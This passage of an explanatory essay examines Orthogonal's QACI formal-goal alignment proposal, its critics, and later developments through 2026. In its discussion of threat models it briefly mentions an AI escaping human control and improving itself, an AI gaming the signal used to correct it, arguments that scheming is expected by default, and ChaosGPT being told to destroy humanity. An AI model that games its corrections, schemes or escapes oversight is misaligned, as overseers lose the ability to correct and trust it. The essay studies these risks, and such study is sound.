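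They also disagreed about moral uncertainty. The supporter considered it a normal part of maximising expected utility, with limits on utility to stop extreme theories from dominating. The critic replied that some moral theories don't fit expected utility, and that it is unclear how to weigh those that do against each other. QACI limits utility in this way, since every score lies between 0 and 1. It leaves Cindy to decide how to weigh the theories, and the AI has to act before it knows what she would decide.

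For the early period, the supporter suggested adapting something like the Hippocratic principle, which requires an AI to avoid making things worse as judged by its user's own values and beliefs. The difficulty is stating this principle in QACI without referring directly to those values and beliefs, because avoiding such references is QACI's main advantage over PreDCA.

A rule like that could also stop the AI from ever acting. The critic raised this too, since an AI has to be confident enough in its short-term guesses to do something useful. The AI can do nothing by returning an empty command. Under expected scores, this option is treated like any other, so if doing nothing scores 0.5 and finding out more scores 0.8, the AI acts. But if the makers require a 99 percent probability of doing no harm and no other action exceeds 95 percent, AI₀ returns the empty command. The makers lose little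 if they can give it more computing time and try again. If they built the same requirement into AI₁, it might wait indefinitely while someone else built an AI without the requirement. To define "no harm", the makers would also have to define another counterfactual, what would have happened otherwise.

### Whether a capable enough AI would come too late

One sceptic thought everyone would be dead by the time an AI was powerful enough to implement QACI. The sceptic preferred to align each system with the help of a slightly less capable one. In a hypothetical example, if each step made the AI 50 percent more capable and shifted its values by 0.1 percent, 32 steps would make it about 430,000 times as capable and shift its values by only about 3 percent. Another reader objected that small shifts compound and that nobody knows how many steps there would be.

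QACI's defenders can say that any capable AI needs some goal, and that a rough estimate of a good goal is better than a precise grasp of a bad one. This answers the sceptic only if the first dangerously capable AI can take a formula as its goal. If other developers get there first by a different method, QACI can't be applied to their AI. A commenter on the pointer post added that an AI able to guess correctly about simulated universes could also guess how to design nanotechnology. The capability QACI needs would therefore be dangerous as soon as it existed, and the AI's builders would have little time to finish defining the goal if they hadn't already.

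### The missing program

Leake's correction of the restatement still relies on an ideal reasoner. It passes the whole calculation to an oracle, which knows the probability of every model and what each model's answer implies for every action, and finds the best action. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, the function called AI has the same job. The post describes it as a program that tries to satisfy a scoring function by making a guess with a high expected score, and the mathematics doesn't specify any further how it works.

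No published method builds such a program. Ordinary training doesn't fill the gap, because reinforcement learning adjusts a system according to rewards that a computer calculates again and again during training, and nobody can calculate Score even once. Leake pointed out that QACI produces a utility function that is intractable to compute directly, rather than a reward that is easy to train on. The makers could train on a substitute, such as human ratings of the AI's guesses in simple cases, but they would have no assurance that a system that does well on those ratings would pursue Score in cases that people can't rate.

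The supporter who expected AIs to be more rational than people had no idea how Leake planned to train the system, but guessed that the method would be closer to reinforcement learning than to learning from examples.

Leake has deliberately published nothing on this part. In the dialogue, the stand-in says that once someone publishes a way to make an AI pursue a coherent goal effectively, everyone dies shortly afterwards. Leake therefore asks people with relevant ideas to write privately, and marks several of the open tasks as possibly too dangerous to publish, including turning the one-shot AI into one that acts continuously and making it avoid harmful side effects. The stand-in also argues that the absence of a published solution is little evidence that the problem is hard. That follows if publication would be fatal, but the absence also gives outsiders no evidence that the problem is easy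 or that anyone at Orthogonal has made progress on it.

The secrecy makes sense because the program would accept any scoring function, not just Cindy's. Anyone who obtained it could give it a goal they had written in an afternoon.

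## Why the goal should be pure mathematics: the formal-goal agenda

Orthogonal published the strategy behind QACI on 5 May 2023, a month before the QACI mathematics appeared in June. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* sets two tasks: build a goal that would lead to good worlds when an AI pursues it, and build an AI that takes such a goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. QACI is Orthogonal's best candidate for the first task, while the program needed for the second is still missing. The case for splitting the work this way, and for writing the goal in mathematics, depends on a view of which AI systems will decide the future.

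### Working backwards from a world that survives

Orthogonal uses a method it calls backchaining, in which researchers start with an at least remotely plausible story of the world surviving advanced AI and work out what that story requires. In Orthogonal's story, a superintelligent AI improves itself far beyond human control and still does what its makers would endorse. Such an AI needs a goal that somebody chose and that stays good however hard the AI pursues it. Questions such as what shape human values have, or what GPT-4 wants, don't come up in this story, and Orthogonal thinks people find them confusing because they are the wrong questions. One reader disagreed, arguing that these questions keep the work tied to reality because we live among minds that have values, and we want to prevent a mind that would endanger them.

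Orthogonal calls the AI in the story a "strong agent pursuing a coherent goal". It expects the first such agent to cause human extinction unless somebody picked its goal well, and it thinks ordinary progress on current AI could produce one whose goal nobody picked. It also doubts that anyone could repair such a system later, a view summed up in its slogan "You do not align AI; you build aligned AI." It considers most published work on steering the internals of current systems misguided and harmful. Current AI could still help people design the new system, and Orthogonal thought it might eventually ask the large AI companies to merge with it and help.

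Orthogonal wrote that its plan would not save more than half of all possible worlds, and maybe not even a tenth. Its aim was to raise the share that survive. If the plan raised the chance of survival from 1 percent to 3 percent, it would triple the number of surviving worlds and still usually fail. Orthogonal favoured governance and coordination but thought they could gain a few years at most, and it worried that warnings about AI would impress governments enough to make them join the race.

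Readers most directly questioned the step in which people lose control of the AI. Orthogonal believes that an AI has to get out of our hands and improve itself enormously to save the world. One critic asked why, and added that releasing such an AI into the present world would be reckless even if everyone trusted the design, because a few companies hold huge amounts of data and the internet lets a program reach almost anything. The critic argued that people who might be wrong about their design should also prepare the world's infrastructure for an AI that turns out badly. Backchaining doesn't rule out this preparation, but Orthogonal thought there was too little time for it.

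### Concepts that change and formulas that do not

Many alignment proposals try to make an AI care about something in its own model of the world, such as its concept of a person. Orthogonal argues that an AI's ontology, the set of basic concepts it uses to describe the world, can break down and change as the AI learns. The goal may then mean something different or nothing at all.

People have the same problem. In *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, Jozdien (2024) imagines meeting an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. We could truthfully tell him that there are no souls, and he might conclude that he can treat animals however he likes. But he was asking about souls to find out whether it matters what happens to animals. To help him, we would have to explain that souls are not really what he cares about and then discuss welfare and moral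 status, which he may not have the patience to hear.

Suppose an AI's makers train it to protect people, using millions of examples that all involve ordinary human bodies. Both "living human body" and "mind of the kind humans have" fit every example, but the two concepts give different results once somebody can scan a brain and run the scan on a computer. The training never settled which concept the AI should use, and there may be nobody to explain which one was meant. The AI could then destroy the scans as worthless files, or decide that the bodies are no longer necessary.

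A mathematical expression doesn't have this weakness. There are 25 primes below 100 whether the world consists of atoms, fields or cells on a grid, so an AI that revises its physics has no reason to revise that answer. A formula is also easier to pass to a successor. The AI can copy it bit for bit and check the copy, while a concept learned by a neural network exists only as a pattern in that network and would need to be translated into the successor's.

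One alternative is to keep correcting the AI's desires as its concepts change, but *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes dangers in doing this too much or too little. The AI may learn to game the signal used to correct it, or, if it gets too little correction, it has to extend its old concepts to new situations by itself, which can go wrong in an ontological crisis, for example. Orthogonal hopes to avoid both problems by fixing the goal before the AI exists, in terms that never need extending.

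This works for the expression itself. One critic's objection, that even the foundations of mathematics might shift because experts still argue about them, seems minor for QACI. Experts who prefer different foundations still agree on what a short program prints after ten steps. The usual axioms don't settle whether some programs ever halt, but a program that reads a file from a computer's memory is unlikely to be one of them.

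The more serious difficulty is that a formula whose meaning never changes may have failed to refer to Cindy from the start. The person it picks out depends on the assumptions about physics, the rule for counterfactuals and the weights for locations, all of which its designers choose using their present concepts. If they have misunderstood physics in a way that matters, an AI that discovers the truth will not correct the formula. A goal written in ordinary concepts leaves room for an AI to work out what people meant, as we can with the altruist. Orthogonal's approach rules out good reinterpretations along with bad ones, except that Cindy can still revise her own concepts during the imagined weeks.

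An AI also has to care about the goal its formula defines. In a related debate, a writer imagined talking to an alien until both agreed exactly what humans mean by happiness, and pointed out that the alien might still not care about human happiness. A formula leaves less to explain, but giving an AI a formula doesn't make it any more likely to pursue the goal. If the program that reads the formula is a trained network, further learning could change its tendency to pursue formulas, much as it could change a concept. The argument from changing concepts therefore supports a formal goal only if the AI is also built to keep pursuing it.

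The critic of foundations also thought the picture too static and wanted alignment to be a process that never ends. This is close to the objection about locking in the values of 2023. Leake has answered a similar argument in much the same way, by separating basic values from the preferences that serve them. But Leake admits that real people confuse the two and that their values drift. Someone still has to find out which values are basic, and QACI gives that job to Cindy.

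### Diamonds, gliders and files

One reader of the strategy wanted to see the approach applied to smaller problems first, including an AI that maximises diamonds. Diamond maximisation is an old exercise in the field because it looks like a simple goal and involves no ethics. Orthogonal replied that it is harder than alignment and that aiming at it is a mistake.

The claim makes sense once we compare what each definition has to do. A diamond is carbon with its atoms bonded in a certain pattern. If the AI finds out that atoms are disturbances in a field, somebody has to say which disturbances count. The AI also has to apply the definition to all the matter it can reach. It will exploit any gap in the definition by looking for the easiest thing to make that still qualifies, such as very small crystals or some exotic substance that satisfies the wording.

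QACI only has to find one file, and Orthogonal expects pure information to depend less on physics than a material object does. The file already exists, and the AI gains nothing by copying it unless the copies change the result.

Another reader asked how this related to research on finding gliders in the Game of Life. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells that make it up keep changing, and a definition has to cover what happens when it collides with something. Orthogonal grouped gliders with strawberries and diamonds as objects that are incredibly complicated to point to reliably. It also doubted that pointing to them would lead to any solution, whereas a file can lead to Cindy and, through her, to a long deliberation.

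The comparison is fair for the file but less fair for QACI as a whole, because a file is useful only if the formula can also insert a question and determine what a person would have replied. Those steps involve Cindy's room and brain, where a definition can go wrong in as many ways as a definition of diamond can. The formula doesn't have to define a brain, but it still has to leave hers intact. Even so, QACI requires getting one chain of events right, whereas the diamond-maker has to get a boundary right everywhere.

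### Good from some point onwards

Most safety methods can show at best that an AI behaves well up to its present level of capability. People test a model, correct it and release it, then worry whether the next, more capable one will behave as well. Orthogonal instead wants a goal that is "eventually aligned", meaning good from some level of capability upwards, with no upper limit.

The formal-goal agenda has two steps. The first is to choose a mathematical goal that would lead to desirable actions if pursued by an oracle, an imagined AI with unlimited computing power that can work out the exact value of any expression. The second is to design a real AI, with limited computing power, that estimates the goal's expression well enough to take satisfactory actions. As the AI becomes more capable, its estimates get closer to the oracle's values, so it should behave better.

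The makers then have to launch an AI that has already passed the point where its estimates are good enough. They can't work out where that point is just from knowing that the AI is eventually aligned. A sequence can be 0 for its first trillion terms and 1 from then on. Its limit is 1, but we can't infer the millionth term from that limit. In the same way, a proof that the oracle would act well wouldn't show how well a particular machine acts.

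It also makes testing much less informative. If a small version of the AI does something foolish, a defender can say it was below the threshold. If it does something sensible, it may just be too weak to find the strange actions that the formula rewards by mistake. Suppose an AI can cause a catastrophe at level 5 of some scale and understands its goal well enough at level 8. Testing a version at level 6 is dangerous, and testing one at level 4 shows little about how the AI will behave at level 8. The makers would have to skip the levels in between, or rely on the AI to judge its own uncertainty correctly.

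### The demand for something that works in weak systems

The reader who asked about diamonds thought that a robust plan should work at every scale and fail gently. It should not depend on solving only the hardest version of the problem or need superintelligence to avoid disaster. Like the commenter on the dialogue, the reader wanted a way to raise an AI's capability slowly. The reader also suggested finding out what symbols refer to and making an AI accept correction as other easier problems on which to test QACI.

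Orthogonal answered that it had recently changed QACI to score actions instead of worlds. A weaker system could then return a weaker action, such as a textbook from the future or readable advice on how to end the period of greatest risk. A stronger one might explain how to build an AI that accepts correction.

For example, suppose Cindy's function gives 0.7 to a sound textbook, 0.95 to a program that launches a good successor, and 0 to a program with a serious flaw. A weak AI that thinks its program has a 40 percent chance of being good expects a score of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 from it, so it returns the textbook. A stronger AI that is 90 percent sure expects 0.855, so it returns the program. The switch comes at about 74 percent, a threshold that follows from the scores, so nobody has to set it separately.

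But the AI has to judge itself correctly. If the weak system believes its chance is 90 percent when it is really 40 percent, it returns the program, and the true expected score is 0.38. The makers could protect themselves by letting the AI output only plain text, though people might follow instructions in the text without understanding them.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with eventual alignment. To give good advice, a weak system must already estimate fairly well what Cindy's long deliberation would approve. Eventual alignment implies this only for systems above some capability threshold, and Orthogonal doesn't explain why a system that can merely write a textbook would be above it. Scoring actions is an improvement because it makes modest actions possible, but a weak system's modest action could still be bad advice. Nobody has used QACI to solve any of the easier problems that the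 reader listed.

### Fuzzy morality and many moving parts

Some readers rejected the idea of expressing morality in mathematics. One said that no equation could tell a rescue robot how to save a person from a burning house. Another argued that moral judgement relies on recognising vague features that large groups of neurons represent together, and that nobody can compress these into simple mathematics. This reader uses little mathematics when thinking about morality and would not trust a formula to make their own decisions, so they would not trust one to guide an AI.

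This would be a powerful objection to a formula that listed moral rules, but QACI's formula points to a person and leaves the vague features in her brain. Orthogonal says that a formal goal must consist of mathematics, but that the work is not fundamentally about thinking mathematically.

The objection comes back at the end of the chain, because the last Cindy has to return a function. She can avoid compressing her judgement by making the function ask her again. For an action *a*, it could be

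*u*(*a*) = Eval(QACI("How good is this action, from 0 to 1? " + *a*))

This formula is one line long, and Cindy does the judging in another imagined week. The formula works only as well as she can assess an action within that week, or within whatever longer chain she starts. She would do fine with the burning house, but she would need tools and many copies of herself to assess a million lines of code. So morality doesn't have to fit into a formula, but somebody's judgement has to be good enough to assess actions no human has ever assessed.

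Other critics disliked the number of assumptions. In the comments on Cindy's story, one person strongly expected clever schemes in general to be doomed, and thought QACI lacked a security mindset. Another answered that this rule of thumb is nearly always right but would also dismiss the rare scheme that works, so people should look for the specific flaw. The critics replied that looking for flaws is ordinary caution, while a security mindset requires a very good reason to believe there are none, because an intelligent adversary will find the weakest assumption.

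At least nine parts all have to work: the model of physics, the discount for time, the location formula, the comparison of pasts, the insertion of the question, the signature, the chain of replies, the combination of scores and the AI itself. If each has a 95 percent chance of being right and they fail independently, the probability that all nine work is about 63 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 39 percent. These figures are too optimistic if a hostile civilisation is attacking, since it wouldn't pick a part at random.

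Leake replied that a plan without many moving parts would be lovely but is probably not what we get, and that QACI isn't especially complicated compared with other proposals. That comparison doesn't make any of the nine parts safer. It matters only if we have to choose a proposal soon, which Orthogonal believed we do.

People in the same discussion disagreed about whether QACI solves the right problem. A sceptic thought that deciding what to do with an AI that accepts any goal was not really the difficult part. Leake said that to some extent it was, and asked what the sceptic would do with such an AI. The sceptic wasn't sure, but suspected that if people were still alive by then, they would have found better methods, such as ways to make an AI accept correction. A supporter took a middle position, arguing that if QACI defines a goal that leads to a good future, that is concrete progress,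 even though nobody can yet train an AI to pursue a goal of our choosing.

### Language models and the argument from survival

By June 2023, chatbots had convinced many people that advanced AI would be a language model. In the dialogue, Leake's stand-in says that researchers who try to align language models are chasing an illusion. The stand-in believes that publishing a way to build a goal-pursuing AI would kill everyone, so nobody alive could have seen it happen. On this view, we see impressive language models because they are as impressive as AI can get without killing everyone, rather than because powerful AI looks like them. The stand-in likewise says that people dismiss self-improving AI as irrelevant because they have survived only in worlds where it does not yet exist.

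The dialogue compares us with someone who has survived twenty rounds of Russian roulette with a quantum gun and concludes that the gun is broken. If a working gun fires with probability one half each time, the chance of surviving twenty rounds is about one in a million. An onlooker who at first thought there was a 1 percent chance that the gun was broken would now put that chance above 99.99 percent. According to the stand-in, the player should not reason this way, because players have survived in every branch where they can reason at all.

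How much this matters for AI depends on how much we should update on the fact that we are alive. Suppose we start with equal confidence in two hypotheses. Under the first, goal-pursuing AI is easy to discover, and only 10 percent of worlds like ours survive this long. Under the second, it is hard to discover, and all of them do. Ordinary reasoning reduces our confidence in the first hypothesis to about 9 percent. If we don't update on our survival, it stays at 50 percent. In an undated later comment, Leake says we should update, but by less than if we could survive an AI takeover and observe it.

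Survival also isn't evidence that goal-pursuing AI is easy to find, and Leake's stand-in accepts that the case for that has to come from reasoning about how such systems work. One commenter reasoned this way but concluded that inventing a catastrophic AI may take a large minimum of computing power, experiments and thinking time, which people may not have reached yet. If so, most worlds like ours would have survived so far without any luck. Another commenter said that capability, rather than the pursuit of a goal, makes an AI deadly, and gave the example of ChaosGPT. This agent was built from a language model and told to destroy humanity, but it did little more than produce rambling text about nuclear weapons.

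The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 pose a further challenge to the dialogue. They write software, operate computers and can work on one task for hours. Developers train them on human text, then on people's ratings and on tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether code passes its tests. This training shapes what the agents do without anyone supplying a formula for what they should ultimately want.

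If Leake's stand-in meant that the language models of 2023 were about as impressive as AI could get without killing everyone, the claim was wrong, because these agents are much more capable, pursue objectives over many steps, and have not killed everyone. If the stand-in meant only that no AI we can observe is truly powerful, no agent could refute the claim, because any surviving observer could say the same about whatever AI they saw. The claim would become informative if Leake named in advance something that AI cannot do without ending the world.

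*new version of intro to brain like agi safety* also holds that today's language models are not the AI that matters, but because they have large gaps in planning and carrying out long tasks independently. Each improvement in long tasks counts against this argument but doesn't affect the argument from survival, so this one is easier to test.

The agents are consistent with Orthogonal's May strategy, which already allowed that current methods could produce a strong agent with a goal that nobody chose. Developers who train models to be more persistent may be moving toward such an agent. But the chimera remark is harder to defend if the dangerous agent could develop from a language model, because people who study the goals of language models would then be studying its early stages.

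The good behaviour of today's models doesn't settle much either. Some observers point out that these models follow our intentions as well as understanding them, which is at least some evidence that alignment is easier than people feared. *Foom & Doom 2* says it is implausible that the models' niceness is a front for a hidden plot. But it still argues on general theoretical grounds that we should expect scheming by default, and its main concern is a different kind of system, which learns a model of the world and uses it to plan how to obtain reward. It also says the niceness was clearest before developers turned to training on checkable results.

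Trained agents can be very useful without a formal goal, which weakens the claim that capable systems have to be the kind of agent Orthogonal describes. But they don't show what happens to a goal learned in training once a system rewrites itself, which is the situation Orthogonal wanted a mathematical goal for.

### What has appeared since 2023

Orthogonal began with an optimistic timeline. Leake announced it as a non-profit in Europe that expected significant progress on alignment within "months to years". Orthogonal meant to do the alignment research that other organisations were making time for when they slowed their AI systems.

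The June 2023 formulas are still the latest full public version of QACI on the forums. The main defence since then came from a supporter in April 2024, who said that QACI had lots of problems and that posts about them would probably follow. As of April 2026, Leake's forum profile lists three posts above the 2023 ones, and none is a new version of QACI. One is about two company heads who race to build an AI that satisfies their own values. In another, Leake returns to engineering, his usual subject, and argues that almost everything about the future depends on which of two engineering problems people solve.

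The third, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, continues the work on goals. In it, Leake describes the malign prior, the danger that hostile civilisations dominate the hypotheses, as a strong crux of goal design. The paper's design keeps QACI's long imagined reflection but does not search a universe for a file. A chatbot talks with its user, and every second a hypothetical oracle looks for the text that the user, as they were at the start, would choose to add to the conversation after a long reflection. The formula represents the user by a starting state and a rule for how that state changes. It counts only combinations of the two that reproduce everything the user has typed.

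Leake points out that the AI's hypotheses only need to include someone who would cooperate with the real user, not a perfect copy of the user. Leake proposes finding such a hypothesis with a prior over the user's beliefs, rather than by ranking programs by length. The prior would favour beliefs that are fairly consistent and change slowly, and it would include estimates of how many bits of information they contain and how many bits change each second. The user could add claims about themselves, such as a 90 percent probability that they would repeat a text if the chatbot asked them to.

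This is a sketch, and Leake calls its mathematics "mostly pseudomath". The formula multiplies the results for all hypotheses, and a hypothesis that doesn't fit the conversation contributes 0, so every possible reply scores 0. Adding the results, which Leake mentions as an alternative, avoids this flaw. Leake's more serious worry is that a version that ranks rules of inference by simplicity might turn out to be a ranking of programs, which would bring back the hostile hypotheses.

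In an undated comment, Leake discusses researchers inside a chain of imagined intervals who can run enormous computations, and suggests that they either never use this power or wait until they have proved that each computation is safe. Leake has also become more interested in slowing AI down, and thinks that giving money to groups such as PauseAI does more good than investing it in the chip maker Nvidia. This is a modest endorsement, but Orthogonal had expected little from such efforts in 2023.

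Other people share Orthogonal's worry that alignment is behind schedule. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a start-up that works on alignment theory, have founded a non-profit called Sequent because "alignment is not on track". Sequent will work on several neglected lines of research and look for techniques that give more confidence in the safety of superintelligent AI. Its founders do not necessarily share Orthogonal's belief in formal goals.

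Orthogonal may still be pursuing QACI even though no newer paper on it has appeared on the forums. Orthogonal's *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* says that the organisation publishes its research mainly on its own website and discusses it on its Discord server. Leake made unlisted posts a normal way for Orthogonal to publish, and has removed some posts from public lists because other people were careless with dangerous information. In March 2026, Leake's profile still listed Leake as head of research at Orthogonal, and a donation page still carried Leake's founding announcement.
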